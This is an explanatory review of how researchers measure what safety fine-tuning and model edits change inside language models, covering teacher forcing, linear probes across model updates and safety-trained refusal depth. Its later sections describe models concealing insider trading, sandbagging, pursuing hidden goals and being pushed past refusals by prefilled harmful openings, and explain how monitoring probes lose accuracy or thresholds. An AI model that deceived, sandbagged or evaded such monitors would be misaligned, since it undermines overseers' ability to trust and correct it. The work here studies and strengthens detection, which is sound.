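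A model that writes the new answer after an edit may not choose it in a multiple-choice question. In free generation, the model edited with UltraEdit wrote the new answer 58.5% of the time. When Gu and colleagues gave it a multiple-choice question with both the old and the new answer, it chose the new one 37.3% of the time, hardly more than the unedited model's 33.7%. They conclude that some editing methods make a model produce an answer without replacing what is in its memory. But a multiple-choice question also tests behaviour rather than memory, and an edit that works only for one kind of prompt would give the same result.

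### Decoding text from brain recordings

Research on turning brain activity into text had a similar problem. In these experiments, electrodes on the scalp record electrical activity (EEG) while people read sentences. One network turns the recording into vectors, and a language model turns the vectors into text. *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (Jo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) found that earlier work had tested such systems with teacher forcing, so the language model received the correct words of the sentence it was supposed to decode.

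Jo and colleagues tested three language models with and without teacher forcing, and also replaced the recordings with random noise during training, testing or both. They report that teacher forcing raised scores at least threefold. In their tables, the score for matching single words rose by a factor of 2.6 to 4.5 when the input was EEG. With the language model BART, the results on one set of reading tasks were:

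| Training and test input | Teacher forcing | Free generation |
|---|---|---|
| EEG | 39.3% | 13.7% |
| Random noise | 39.7% | 14.2% |

One participant had read a lukewarm film review. With teacher forcing, the system trained on EEG and the system trained on noise produced the same garbled sentence, which included correct words such as "good", "but" and "one". In free generation, the EEG system wrote about someone's election to the US House of Representatives.

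Without teacher forcing, the scores were low but not zero. They were just as high for noise, so they came from the language model's general knowledge of what sentences look like. Had the test used only free generation and no noise, someone might have taken the scores for weak evidence of decoding.

In a later test, a program had to decide which of two sentences a system's output matched. *Escaping the BLEU Trap* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 95.7% accuracy for an earlier system with teacher forcing and exactly 50%, or chance, without it. Without teacher forcing, the system wrote the same sentence for every input. With it, the supplied words had been enough to identify the right sentence. The paper's own system reached 72.3% without teacher forcing, and its output turned to gibberish when noise replaced its input recordings, so it did depend on them.

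Recordings may contain usable information even when a model fails to produce the right text from them. In *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) recorded two people silently repeating the same sentences over several days. They trained networks to turn each recording into a vector close to the one that a language model gives the sentence. For the network based on BART, the correlation between the two vectors was 0.15 with real recordings and 0.06 with noise, while the scores for generated text were almost the same (14.4% and 14.2%). The network therefore extracted something from the signal that the scores for generated text didn't show. But the sentences also appeared in the training recordings, so it may have learned to recognise familiar sentences without being able to decode new ones.

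### From scores to activations

The main flaw in teacher-forced scoring is that it credits the model for information in the supplied text. This flaw doesn't apply directly to activation differences, because they aren't compared with a correct answer and anything the supplied tokens contribute equally to both models cancels out.

But a supplied answer can hide a difference, as when a base model is given the edited model's refusal. At the end of the question, the edited model may predict "Wilhelm" and the base model "Albert", but after "Wilhelm Conrad" both will predict "Röntgen". Averaging over the answer would dilute the effect of the edit, which should be clearest at the last token of the question. A probe for the name Röntgen would also succeed on both models once the text contains the name, much as the decoding systems succeeded with noise.

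Liu and colleagues provide a direct comparison between an internal change and a teacher-forced score. They used MEMIT, a method that changes weights in several layers, to edit 2,000 facts at once. One of its settings limits how much the new weights change a layer's output on unrelated text, and Liu and colleagues weakened this limit by a factor of 10,000. On ZsRE, the results for unrelated questions were:

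| | Before editing | Strongest limit | Weakest limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in the first edited layer's output | 0 | 0.00005 | 0.40 |
| Teacher-forced token accuracy | 38.5% | 39.4% | 42.9% |
| Same top token after the question as before editing | 100% | 82.6% | 29.4% |

The internal change grew several thousandfold, and by the end the model's first choice of answer token had changed for seven in ten questions. The teacher-forced score rose slightly, which on its own would suggest that the edits had done no harm. Across all the settings, larger internal changes always went with larger changes in the prediction after the question, so in this case the activations were a better guide to the model's next word than the score was.

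All three rows in the table come from given text, so the problem was the reference answer rather than teacher forcing itself. Comparing the two models' predictions after the question avoids this problem but covers only the first token of the answer. *KLOD* (2026) describes an editing method that tries to limit such changes in prediction during the edit, at every position of the question and answer, but those positions are also given text.

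### Internal changes without a change in output

Defenders of same-text comparisons can also reply that an activation difference may be real even if the output doesn't change. Suppose refusal training raises the probability that E begins its answer to the embezzlement question by refusing, from 0.01% to 30%, while advice remains more likely. If both models always choose the most likely word, they will write the same first word. But their activations must differ because their predictions do, and a researcher who sampled a hundred answers from each model would see refusals from E.

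A change inside the model can also leave every sampled answer to one prompt unaffected. Training might lead E's middle layers to represent more clearly that the request is illegal, while later layers use this information only when the sum is large. A comparison on a question about a small sum would then find an internal change that has no effect on the answer, even though it would affect answers about large sums.

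Recording activations, whether on given text or on E's own answers, can't show that a change affects what E writes. To show that, a researcher has to alter the activations while E generates and see whether its answers change.

### Intervening during generation

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) illustrates one way to do this. The researchers took a model's activations just before it answered two groups of prompts, one of which had led to responses they classed as derailed. They subtracted one group's average from the other's to get a vector v. Then they let the model answer new prompts, always taking the most probable token, and added αv at layer 40 at every position, where α sets the strength and direction of the change. They graded the answers and ran the model with α = 0 to check whether software differences alone had changed the output.

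Here v came from two groups of prompts in one model, but a researcher can use the difference between two models in the same way. Adding the difference, E's activations minus B's, to B tests whether it is enough to produce the new behaviour, and subtracting it from E tests whether E's behaviour depends on it. Amplifying the difference in E, as the Activation Difference Lens does, can reveal what the training was about, but strong amplification may also produce behaviour that E never shows without steering. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* therefore instructed its agent to verify every hypothesis by questioning both models. If E behaved unusually only under steering, the agent had to look for a question that would bring out the behaviour without it.

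A change in the answers isn't enough, because pushing along almost any direction can change something. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) counts a steering vector as valid only if it moves a judge's score for the intended behaviour in the right direction and doesn't move it significantly in the wrong direction in any context. Whether a vector passes depends on the layer and strength. Vectors can also affect other behaviours. In Gemma 3 4B, steering toward minimal answers lowered the score for giving examples by 0.92, and steering toward initiative raised it by 0.91.

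A lack of effect from steering is only weak evidence that the difference doesn't matter. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that steering was slightly better than prompting at producing personality traits (90.8 against 87.9) but much worse at making a model imitate public figures (51.4 against 89.1), which requires knowledge about them. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) tested steering vectors made by subtracting average activations in Gemma 2 9B. Their score fell from 2.76 for the broadest behaviours to 0.07 for the most specific, while prompting stayed at about 3. A single edited fact is about as specific as a behaviour can be, so steering is likely to fail even if the difference matters.

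For an edited fact, replacing an activation is probably a better test. The researcher gives the edited model the question, swaps in the base model's activation at the last token in one layer, and lets the edited model generate its answer. If the model returns to the old answer, the new answer depended on the difference at that point. Both models have received the same tokens by then, and the researcher hasn't supplied any of the answer. Replacing the edited model's activation with one equally far from it in a random direction would show whether any change of that size has the same effect.

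The researcher should then grade the complete answer, because a change in the first token may not last. In Zhou's test on school maths problems, replacing one token of the edited model's solution with the base model's choice lowered accuracy by only about three points.

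## Can one probe be read across models and text sources?

The embezzlement example used invented probe scores, on the assumption that one probe works equally well in both models and on both answers. In practice, researchers train a probe on one model's activations over one kind of text, then often apply it to an edited model, to freely generated answers, or to both. The score can then change even if the property it is meant to measure has not.

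### How a score can move when the property doesn't

A linear probe computes a score s = w·h + b from the activation h and flags the text if s reaches a threshold T. Only the part of h that lies along the direction w affects the score.

Suppose that in the original model the scores of harmless requests average 0 and those of harmful requests average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The researcher sets T at 2.33, so the probe flags 1% of harmless requests. AUROC, the usual measure of a probe's accuracy, is the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The table shows what the same probe would do in an edited model that separates the two kinds of request just as well as before:

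| What the edit did | AUROC | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.92 | 1% | 37% |
| Raised every score by 1 | 0.92 | 9% | 75% |
| Stretched all scores by a factor of 1.5 | 0.92 | 6% | 67% |
| Rotated the harmful direction by 30° | 0.89 | 1% | 28% |

In the last row, the direction from the average harmless activation to the average harmful one has rotated 30° away from w. If each group's activations are spread equally in all directions, this rotation multiplies the distance between the groups' average scores by cos 30° ≈ 0.87.

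New text can have similar effects even when the weights stay the same. If the new texts are longer or more formal than the old ones, their scores may all be higher. The probe may also have learned a cue in the wording. If most of the harmful training requests contained words like "kill", the probe may flag a programmer's question about how to kill a process.

### From a base model to its descendants

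Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, changed the weights and kept the text fixed. Tsatsos trained a probe for harmful requests on each of four pretrained models, then applied it unchanged to two descendants of that model: the developer's chat version and a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning the original on 800,000 examples curated with its R1 model.

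The training prompts came from XSTest, a set of 450 safe and unsafe requests that share alarming words. Each test used prompt types the probe had not trained on. All the models in a family read the same tokens, and Tsatsos averaged their activations over the last eight. Users send such requests in normal use too, but chat models would then receive them inside a chat template, which Tsatsos left out.

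| Original model | AUROC in the original | Change in the reasoning model | Change in the chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003 | −0.006 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.908 | −0.011 | +0.017 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003 | +0.027 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010 | +0.006 |

The probes worked about as well in the descendants as in the original models, although the data can't rule out losses of a few hundredths. On a second set of prompts, from the OR-Bench benchmark, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053.

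The activations had changed considerably. In a preliminary run, the reasoning models' activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.79 to 0.96 with those of the original models. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 30° to 35° in the reasoning models and by 17° to 34° in the chat models. Larger rotations were not associated with larger losses. Tsatsos also built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", and most of these rotated by similar amounts in the reasoning models. The rotation is therefore not evidence that distillation affected the representation of harm in particular.

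The probes also kept 88% to 98% of the separation that a new probe could find in the reasoning models, more than the 82% to 86% that the cosine rule predicts from the angles. One likely reason is that a trained probe's w doesn't point exactly along the line between the two averages, so part of that line's rotation can be in directions that don't affect the probe's output.

Refusal training may degrade a probe more than distillation does. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also tested probes on XSTest, before and after small amounts of fine-tuning on refusals. The probes' AUROC fell by roughly 0.08 to 0.10 on Qwen2.5-3B, and 256 training examples were enough to lower it by 0.081 on the 7B version. Refusal training is much closer to the change from B to E than distillation is, because it targets the response to harmful requests. The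 loss was much smaller when the probe's input was each activation's similarities to a fixed set of reference texts instead of the activation itself. Rotating the whole space leaves these similarities unchanged.

### Checkpoints that barely changed

Tsatsos's preliminary run also included models trained from the same originals by reinforcement learning alone. Their activations on the XSTest prompts were almost identical to the originals', with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.9998, and the probes' AUROC changed by at most 0.002. Tsatsos left these models out of the main study and warns against drawing conclusions from them about reinforcement learning in general, because models that barely changed can't be used to test whether a probe still works after a model changes.

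One of them was a SimpleRL version of Qwen2.5-32B, apparently the one that Meng and colleagues found to be three times as accurate as its base model on competition maths. So two models can have nearly identical activations on one set of prompts even if they behave very differently on others.

Reinforcement learning can also make a probe less accurate. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) studies a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model during reinforcement learning on coding problems. Each prompt pairs names with tasks, adds distracting text and then asks for one name's task. A probe fitted to the original model has to identify that task from the activation at the end of the prompt. Its accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714 over the course of training.

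*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared the directions of probes for whether the model is being tested across the stages of OLMo's training. The directions after supervised fine-tuning, preference training and the final reasoning stage had cosine similarities of at least 0.998 with one another. The pretrained model's direction had a similarity with them of 0.72 at 7 billion parameters and 0.83 at 32 billion, or angles of about 44° and 34°. Nearly all of the rotation in this direction therefore happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning.

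### The same ranking with the wrong threshold

AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so a probe can keep its AUROC in a new model even if its old threshold no longer works. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts in the older model, then applied the same probe and threshold to the newer one. Across 18 such comparisons, the share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one, but no AUROC changed by more than 0.006.

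The largest change came between the pretrained Mistral 7B and its chat version. The share of harmless prompts the probe flagged rose from 1.0% to 15.1%, and the share of harmful ones rose from 40% to 79%. Scores had risen for both kinds of prompt, and the chat model separated them no better than the pretrained one. When Shire and Kim reset the threshold so that the probe again flagged 1% of harmless prompts, it caught only 35% of the harmful ones. The higher detection rate at the original threshold is therefore not evidence that chat-tuning made the model represent harm more strongly.

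After an update from one Mistral chat model to the next, scores dropped instead, so the probe's catch rate fell from 74% to 37%. AUROC again barely changed.

Shire and Kim tested whether a shift and a stretch are enough to explain such changes. They took each harmless prompt's old score x and computed the score it would have if only the average μ and the standard deviation σ had changed:

new score = μ_new + (x − μ_old) × σ_new / σ_old

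In 63 comparisons with predictions set in advance, this method estimated the change in the false alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of cases. When only the average was allowed to change, the success rate was 73%. Many of the false alarm rates had hardly moved, which made them easy to predict. Among the 22 that had moved, the success rates were 77% for the full method and 41% when only the average could change.

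The probe's false alarm rate depended heavily on the type of fine-tuning. Shire and Kim fine-tuned the pretrained Mistral model for 25 steps on either general instructions or a safety dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF. At the worst layer, the false alarm rate rose to 1.6 times its target after the general training and to 21 times after the safety training. Both kinds of training moved the average activation almost at right angles to the probe's direction, with cosines of about −0.001 and 0.04 respectively. But the safety training moved it so far (51 standard deviations) that the shift along the probe's direction was still about 51 × 0.04 ≈ 2 standard deviations, compared with about −0.04 for the general training.

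A fixed probe can't show what such a shift means. The safety-trained model may treat every request as somewhat more dangerous, or training may have moved its activations for an unrelated reason, with a small part of that movement happening to lie along w.

### Keeping the probe or refitting it

A researcher comparing B and E can use the probe fitted to B on both models or fit a new one to E's activations. Using the same probe assumes that E represents the property with the same direction, average and scale as B. If it does, the two models' scores are in the same units and the researcher can subtract one from the other. Otherwise, the difference mixes a change in the property with a change in how E represents it.

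Refitting drops this assumption but shows only whether a classifier can still find the property somewhere in E's activations. A refitted probe may succeed by using a direction that E's later layers ignore, or a cue that B's activations also contained. The two probes' scores also have different scales, so subtracting one from the other would be meaningless, though a researcher can still compare their AUROC. Doing both is more informative than doing either alone:

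| Probe fitted to B, applied to E | Probe refitted to E | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Works as well as in B | Works about as well | The property kept roughly the same direction |
| Works less well | Works as well as B's did in B | The property is still there but in a new direction |
| Works less well | Also works less well | The property is harder to read with a linear probe |

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that the second row is common after fine-tuning, and described the change as "drift rather than erasure". According to Shire and Kim, retraining the probes in that study recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. The coding-trained OLMo model falls between the second and third rows. A probe refitted at each step dropped to 0.792, compared with 0.714 without refitting, so refitting recovered about half of the loss. The rest of the loss could mean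 the information had become harder to read, though another refitted probe in the same paper showed no clear trend.

The comparison with B's original score isn't entirely neutral, because training can make a property easier to read. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) refitted a probe for true statements at each stage of OLMo 3's training and found that the probe made fewer errors after post-training, however many labelled examples it was fitted on. In all eight of Tsatsos's comparisons, a new probe trained on the descendant scored higher than the original probe had in the original model, by up to 0.052. An old probe can therefore keep its accuracy in an edited model and still score lower than a new probe would.

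### When the labels change with the model

Refitting also requires correct labels for the edited model. Labeling is easy if the probe detects a property of the text, because a request for help with embezzlement is harmful whichever model reads it. But if the probe predicts whether the model will refuse, the label for this request is "no" for B and "yes" for E, so a perfect probe should give the two models different scores.

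In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) tested how well probes transfer between six unrelated or loosely related models. They gave two models the same 600 neutral sentences, found the rotation that best aligned their activations, and applied that rotation to the probe. For properties of the prompt, such as whether it is unsafe, the rotated probes kept 94% to 99.5% of the above-chance AUROC of a probe trained on the receiving model. Each probe used the direction between the average activations for prompts with and without the property.

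They then tried to predict sycophancy, defined as the model changing its answer to match the user's opinion. AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.71 for probes based on averages and from 0.82 to 0.62 for probes trained by logistic regression. This was partly because the models gave in to the user on different prompts, so their labels agreed only slightly more than chance (0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). For the probes based on averages, disagreement over labels explained 98% of the drop on prompts where the user's opinion went against the correct answer. Over all 300 prompts it explained 31%, and the rest came from a poorer direction.

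Maps more flexible than a rotation matched the two models' internal states more closely on neutral sentences but made the probes less accurate. These maps shrink directions that vary little in neutral text, and a probe for unusual content may depend on those directions. A probe therefore still needs to be tested on labelled examples in the new model, even if the average alignment is good or the rotation is small.

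### New text in the same model

Changing the text can lower a probe's score more than changing the model's weights. In Tsatsos's original models, the probes trained on XSTest scored 0.88 to 0.93 on other XSTest prompts but only 0.67 to 0.84 on OR-Bench, which has many benign requests that sound harmful. These drops of 0.09 to 0.24 are much larger than any change Tsatsos found between models. OR-Bench may be harder, since the score of a classifier that used only the letters of the prompt also fell, from 0.73 to 0.64. But the probes' advantage over that classifier also shrank in most cases, to as little as 0.03 for Llama.

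Thresholds were even less reliable. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. At their default thresholds, the probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the benign requests that sounded harmful, so they were evidently responding in part to the appearance of harm.

A change in input length can cause a similar problem. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that existing types of probe perform poorly when moved from short inputs to long ones, and they designed new types to handle this change.

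A change of format can also be mistaken for a change in the model. In one of Shire and Kim's comparisons, the pretrained OLMo 2 received plain text and its fine-tuned version received the same prompts in a chat template. False alarms rose almost sixfold, but because the weights and the format both changed, it's impossible to tell how much each contributed. A crossed comparison, in which both models receive both formats, could separate the two effects.

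### Deception in the model's own words

Detecting deception is a harder test, because deception is usually a property of an answer the model writes. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, trained probes on simple data and tested them on more realistic deception. One training set contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to deceive, and the other contained responses to short role-playing scenarios. In the tests, Llama 3.3 70B itself wrote the deceptive responses, concealing insider trading in one setting and deliberately doing badly on safety evaluations (sandbagging) in another.

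AUROC on the test sets was between 0.96 and 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive ones. So a probe trained on artificial examples can work on deception that the same model generates in a new situation. However, ordinary chat responses are easy to distinguish from deceptive ones. An honest trading report is much more similar to a dishonest one, so the 1% rate on chats doesn't show how often the probe would flag honest reports. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues consider the probes' performance insufficient for a robust defence.

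The result has been difficult to extend to smaller models. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on the role-playing data with Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on the other scenarios:

| Test set | Probe trained on role-playing | Probe trained on the test scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Denying insider trading when asked | 0.874 | 0.950 |
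| Reporting on a trade | 0.706 | 0.936 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.869 |

The right-hand column shows that the model's activations did contain the information, but the role-playing probe had learned a direction that worked poorly elsewhere. To find out why, Yoo and Skapars identified the 100 directions along which the role-playing activations varied most. They then used labels from the test scenarios to search for useful subsets of these directions. With sets of 8 to 15 directions, a probe trained only on role-playing performed nearly as well as one trained on the test scenario.

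Most of these were not the directions that the original probe relied on. Two of the directions it relied on most contrasted denials with admissions, largely through explicit words such as "No" and "Yes". That contrast works when liars in the training scenarios deny things, but a sandbagging model lies by choosing a wrong answer. One direction that helped in two of the new scenarios was about hedging and defensive, public-relations language. A language model also chose a useful set by rating descriptions of the directions, without access to the test data. That set raised AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 for trading reports, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 for sandbagging.

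*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar failure in Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, where probes that scored above 0.96 on clean data did far worse when the data changed. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* found that the instructions in the training data explained 70% of a deception probe's performance, and that probes aimed at particular kinds of deception, such as concealment or exaggeration, were on average 20% more accurate.

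### Detectors trained on a model's own lies

Off-policy training data may explain such failures. A probe trained on lies that someone else wrote or scripted may learn how the model represents those texts instead of what happens when the model lies. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, tested this idea at Anthropic by training detectors on models' own lies. The detectors were fine-tuned Gemma 3 models, not linear probes, so training could change their activations. After a conversation, they answered questions such as "Did you lie?" with A or B.

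To collect lies, the researchers asked a model a question neutrally and recorded its answer. They then asked again under pressure, for example by telling the model to protect a client's reputation, and looked for answers that contradicted the first. GPT-5 checked the results and changed about a quarter of the labels. The 12 settings produced about 200,000 examples, including flattery, false claims of inability and made-up explanations for an answer. The researchers also added some lies from existing off-policy datasets.

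Each detector was trained on half of the types of lie and tested on all of them. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new types, hardly better than asking a model without this training. More training and more varied data did not close the gap. Detectors transferred best between similar situations. For example, training on false claims about drawing with text characters helped with deliberate mistakes at chess, because both involve claims of inability, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play.

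So collecting a model's own lies isn't enough to produce a general lie detector. Those lies might still be better training data than other writers' lies, since the study didn't compare these detectors with matched ones trained only on other writers' lies. The lies were also strictly on-policy only for the original Gemma model, before it was trained as a detector, although training it to output one letter may not have changed much about how it processes them.

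The labels may explain part of the failure. A model that plays a company spokesman may not represent its false statement as a lie, and a model that agrees with a user may simply have been unsure. Hopkins and colleagues also suggest that a model may lack information about why it gave an answer. In one setting, a star next to an option led the model to choose it, and the model then justified the choice without mentioning the star. If the computation that produces the explanation has no information about the star's influence, training on self-reports cannot reveal it. A probe on the activations where the model chose the option might still find that influence, so these detectors' failure doesn't imply that linear probes would fail in the same way.

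### Training a model to admit mistakes

A study of honesty training directly compared a model's own text with text it had not written, and the latter worked better. In 2026, Chaurasia, Tan and Li fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on short conversations in which the assistant answers a factual question, wrongly half of the time, and then says truthfully whether it lied. In one version, the wrong answers were mistakes that GPT-4.1 had made itself when sampled ten times per question. The other version used the same questions, but with wrong options that GPT-4.1 had never chosen.

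The researchers then told each model to defend an answer and conceal any mistake, and afterwards asked whether the answer was truthful. They measured how much more often each model confessed after wrong answers than after correct ones. The difference was 48 percentage points for the model trained on foreign mistakes and 5 points for the model trained on its own, which was no better than untrained GPT-4.1. The answers were prefills, which might favour a model trained on foreign text. But the gap between the two models was even larger in a test where they wrote their own side of a tutoring conversation while pursuing a hidden goal, such as getting the user's email address. Only the model trained on foreign mistakes reliably revealed the goal.

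Training on foreign mistakes, which the model would never have made itself, taught it to give wrong answers as well as to confess them. On questions that GPT-4.1 had previously answered correctly, the model trained on foreign mistakes was wrong 48% of the time, compared with 11% for the model trained on its own mistakes. (The post gives the rate for GPT-4.1 without this training as essentially zero in one place and 9% in another.)

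One explanation is that GPT-4.1 believes its own mistakes, so confessing to them teaches it nothing about lying. Chaurasia and colleagues tested this by training one model on mistakes GPT-4.1 rarely made and another on mistakes it made about two thirds of the time. Both were equally bad at admitting the hidden goal. The explanation could still be right if what matters is whether the model ever gives an answer, not how often, because GPT-4.1 never gave any of the foreign mistakes. The result is also provisional because it comes from one model and mostly one training run per version. GPT-4.1's activations aren't public, so nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the two kinds of training changed the same internal representation of honesty.

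## What this means for judging safety fine-tuning

Suppose a developer trains B to refuse harmful requests and wants to know whether the training changed how the model processes such requests or only what it writes. For the training to have literally changed only what B writes, it must have changed only the final step that turns activations into probabilities. If that step is unchanged, different predictions require different activations.

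It is unclear how far the change extends. Refusal training might alter how E's middle layers represent a crime, or it might only raise the score of "I cannot" in the last few layers. It might affect every request for help with embezzlement, or only requests that resemble the training examples. Comparing activations can help answer these questions, but with a badly chosen text, the comparison can miss a real change or make an irrelevant one look important.

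### Prompts on which nothing should change

*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to make a chat model refuse more harmful requests without damaging its other abilities. Comparing the model's activations on harmful and harmless instructions gives a refusal direction. Adding this direction to the activations at every token produces a "teacher" that refuses nearly everything. A student copy of the original model then answers 100 harmful requests, and training moves its predictions toward the teacher's, but only for 50 tokens associated with refusing.

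To check for side effects, Li and colleagues ran the original model, the teacher and the student on 300 general prompts from the AlpacaEval benchmark. They took the last layer's activation at the final token of each prompt and plotted it along two main dimensions. The teacher's activations had moved far from the original model's, but the student's overlapped almost entirely with the original model's, so they report "no such shift" in the student.

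This is reasonable evidence that the training didn't change how the model handles ordinary requests. The student's scores on general benchmarks also barely changed. But we can't conclude that the training left the model's internal processing unchanged, because the projection contained no harmful requests, and those are where the behaviour changed. For Qwen2.5 7B, the average success rate of harmful requests on seven safety benchmarks fell from 4.6% to 1.5%.

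Several features of the measurement also made a shift hard to find. The last layer's activation at the end of a prompt mostly represents the first word of the answer. Both models answer ordinary prompts similarly, so their activations there should be similar too. The plot also keeps only two of the 4,096 dimensions in Llama 3 8B. If the researchers fitted it to all three models together, the teacher's large shift probably determined the main axis, and a smaller change in another direction would not show.

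Fine-tuning may also have had little effect on the two Llama models in the main figure. Their safety scores changed less than those of the Qwen models, from 5.3% to 4.1% for the smaller Llama model and from 3.8% to 3.5% for the larger. Running harmful requests through the same projection would help show whether the change is limited to those requests or small everywhere.

### One difference, two lists of words

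*SafeSteer* also contains an accidental experiment on the choice of text. To find the 50 refusal tokens, the researchers had the teacher and the original model read the same text and looked for tokens that the teacher made more probable. At each position they computed

Δ(v) = log [p_teacher(v) / p_original(v)]

for every token v in the vocabulary. The 200 tokens with the largest values each received a vote, and the 50 tokens with the most votes overall formed the list.

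The text was normally the first few tokens of the teacher's own refusals. When the researchers used only the first token of each refusal, the list for Qwen2.5 7B contained openings such as "Sorry" and "Unfortunately". When they used seven, words that explain a refusal, such as "illegal" and "unethical", moved to the top.

They also tried using text that the original model had written. For Llama 3 8B, the resulting list consisted mostly of line breaks and other formatting tokens. Training on that list raised the success rate of harmful requests on one benchmark from 1% to 75%. The other text had revealed refusal vocabulary when used with the same two models, which differed only by the added vector.

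Li and colleagues attribute the failure to shallow safety training, which affects only the first few words of Llama's answers. Another likely reason is that the prompts were harmless, so the original model's text consisted of ordinary helpful answers. Even a model with a strong tendency to refuse is unlikely to start refusing partway through such an answer.

### Harmful answers that another model wrote

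The idea that safety training is shallow comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They took 330 harmful instructions and had a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo without its safeguards answer them. A pretrained model and its safety-trained chat version then read these fixed answers. At each position k, the researchers computed the KL divergence from the chat model's next-token prediction to the pretrained model's:

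D_k = D(p_chat(· | x, y_<k) ‖ p_pretrained(· | x, y_<k))

Here x is the instruction and y_<k is the part of the harmful answer before position k. For both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later in the answer. Qi and colleagues conclude that most of the divergence caused by safety training occurs in the opening words.

They attribute this to how models are trained. In supervised fine-tuning, people write refusals for the model to imitate, but rarely write answers that start to help and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model's reward depends on its own answers. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never reaches the middle of a harmful answer, so training does little to change what it would do there.

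The word "budget" can mislead here because, by the chain rule, the total divergence from the chat model to the pretrained model is a sum over text that the chat model writes. Llama 2's chat version would hardly ever write the answers in the test, since it opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its answers to these instructions. Only the divergence at the first position is independent of the answer text, because the model has not yet received any of it. The later positions show what the chat model would predict in a situation it seldom reaches by itself.

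Lin and colleagues found that divergence also falls in chat models' ordinary answers, so a fall isn't specific to safety. Running harmless answers by the same writer through both models would show how much of the fall on harmful answers is unrelated to safety.

Besides measuring divergence, Qi and colleagues let the models continue the text. Given only the instruction, the chat models almost never gave harmful answers. When they also received the opening of a harmful answer as a prefill, the rate rose quickly as the prefill got longer, to more than 50%. Starting the answer with a refusal made the pretrained models much less harmful. The pretrained Llama gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% when its answer had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. In both tests, a few words brought one model's behaviour much closer to the other's.

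A second analysis used on-policy text. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2's chat version on 100 harmful examples, which raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps. They then had the fine-tuned model write answers and compared its predictions with the original chat model's at each position, as in replay. The largest changes were again in the first few tokens. This comparison concerns the removal of safety training, but the result makes the pattern less likely to be specific to GPT-3.5's answers.

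Qi and colleagues trained another model on examples that begin with a harmful answer and then turn into a refusal. This training increased the divergence from the unaligned model deeper into harmful answers and made the model more robust to several attacks. The added divergence would have almost no effect in ordinary use, because a model that refuses at the first word never reaches those positions. But it matters a great deal if an attacker can supply the opening of the answer, as anyone can with a model whose weights are public.

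These all measure output, so they can't rule out that the chat model's middle layers still represent a harmful answer as harmful.

### Deeper changes in later work

Later methods have tried to spread the effect of safety training over the whole answer. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) first trains reasoning models to assess a request, identify and justify any harmful intent, refuse, and suggest something safe. It then uses reinforcement learning to reward both the reasoning and the answer. The divergence between the original and trained models stays high throughout the text on safety data and low on general data. Training that adds a passage of reasoning about harm should produce this pattern, and the low divergence on general data again shows that general prompts reveal little about safety training.

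*Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (2025) also reports a divergence spread evenly over the answer, and contrasts this with the result from Qi and colleagues. Its method, SEA, leaves the model's weights unchanged and improves each response in repeated small steps. The divergence is between the first and the improved version of a response, whereas Qi and colleagues compared two sets of weights on the same text. The even spread in SEA therefore doesn't conflict with their finding about trained models.

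### Changes that hold only in some contexts

Safety training can also change behaviour mainly in the situations it covers. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that efforts to shape the character of Anthropic's model Claude often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In such cases, a comparison would correctly show a substantial change if its requests resembled the training data and no change if they did not.

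Lindsey also explains that outputs are becoming less informative because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. After safety training, a model could therefore give the same answer as before while processing the request quite differently, or give a different answer while processing it in much the same way.

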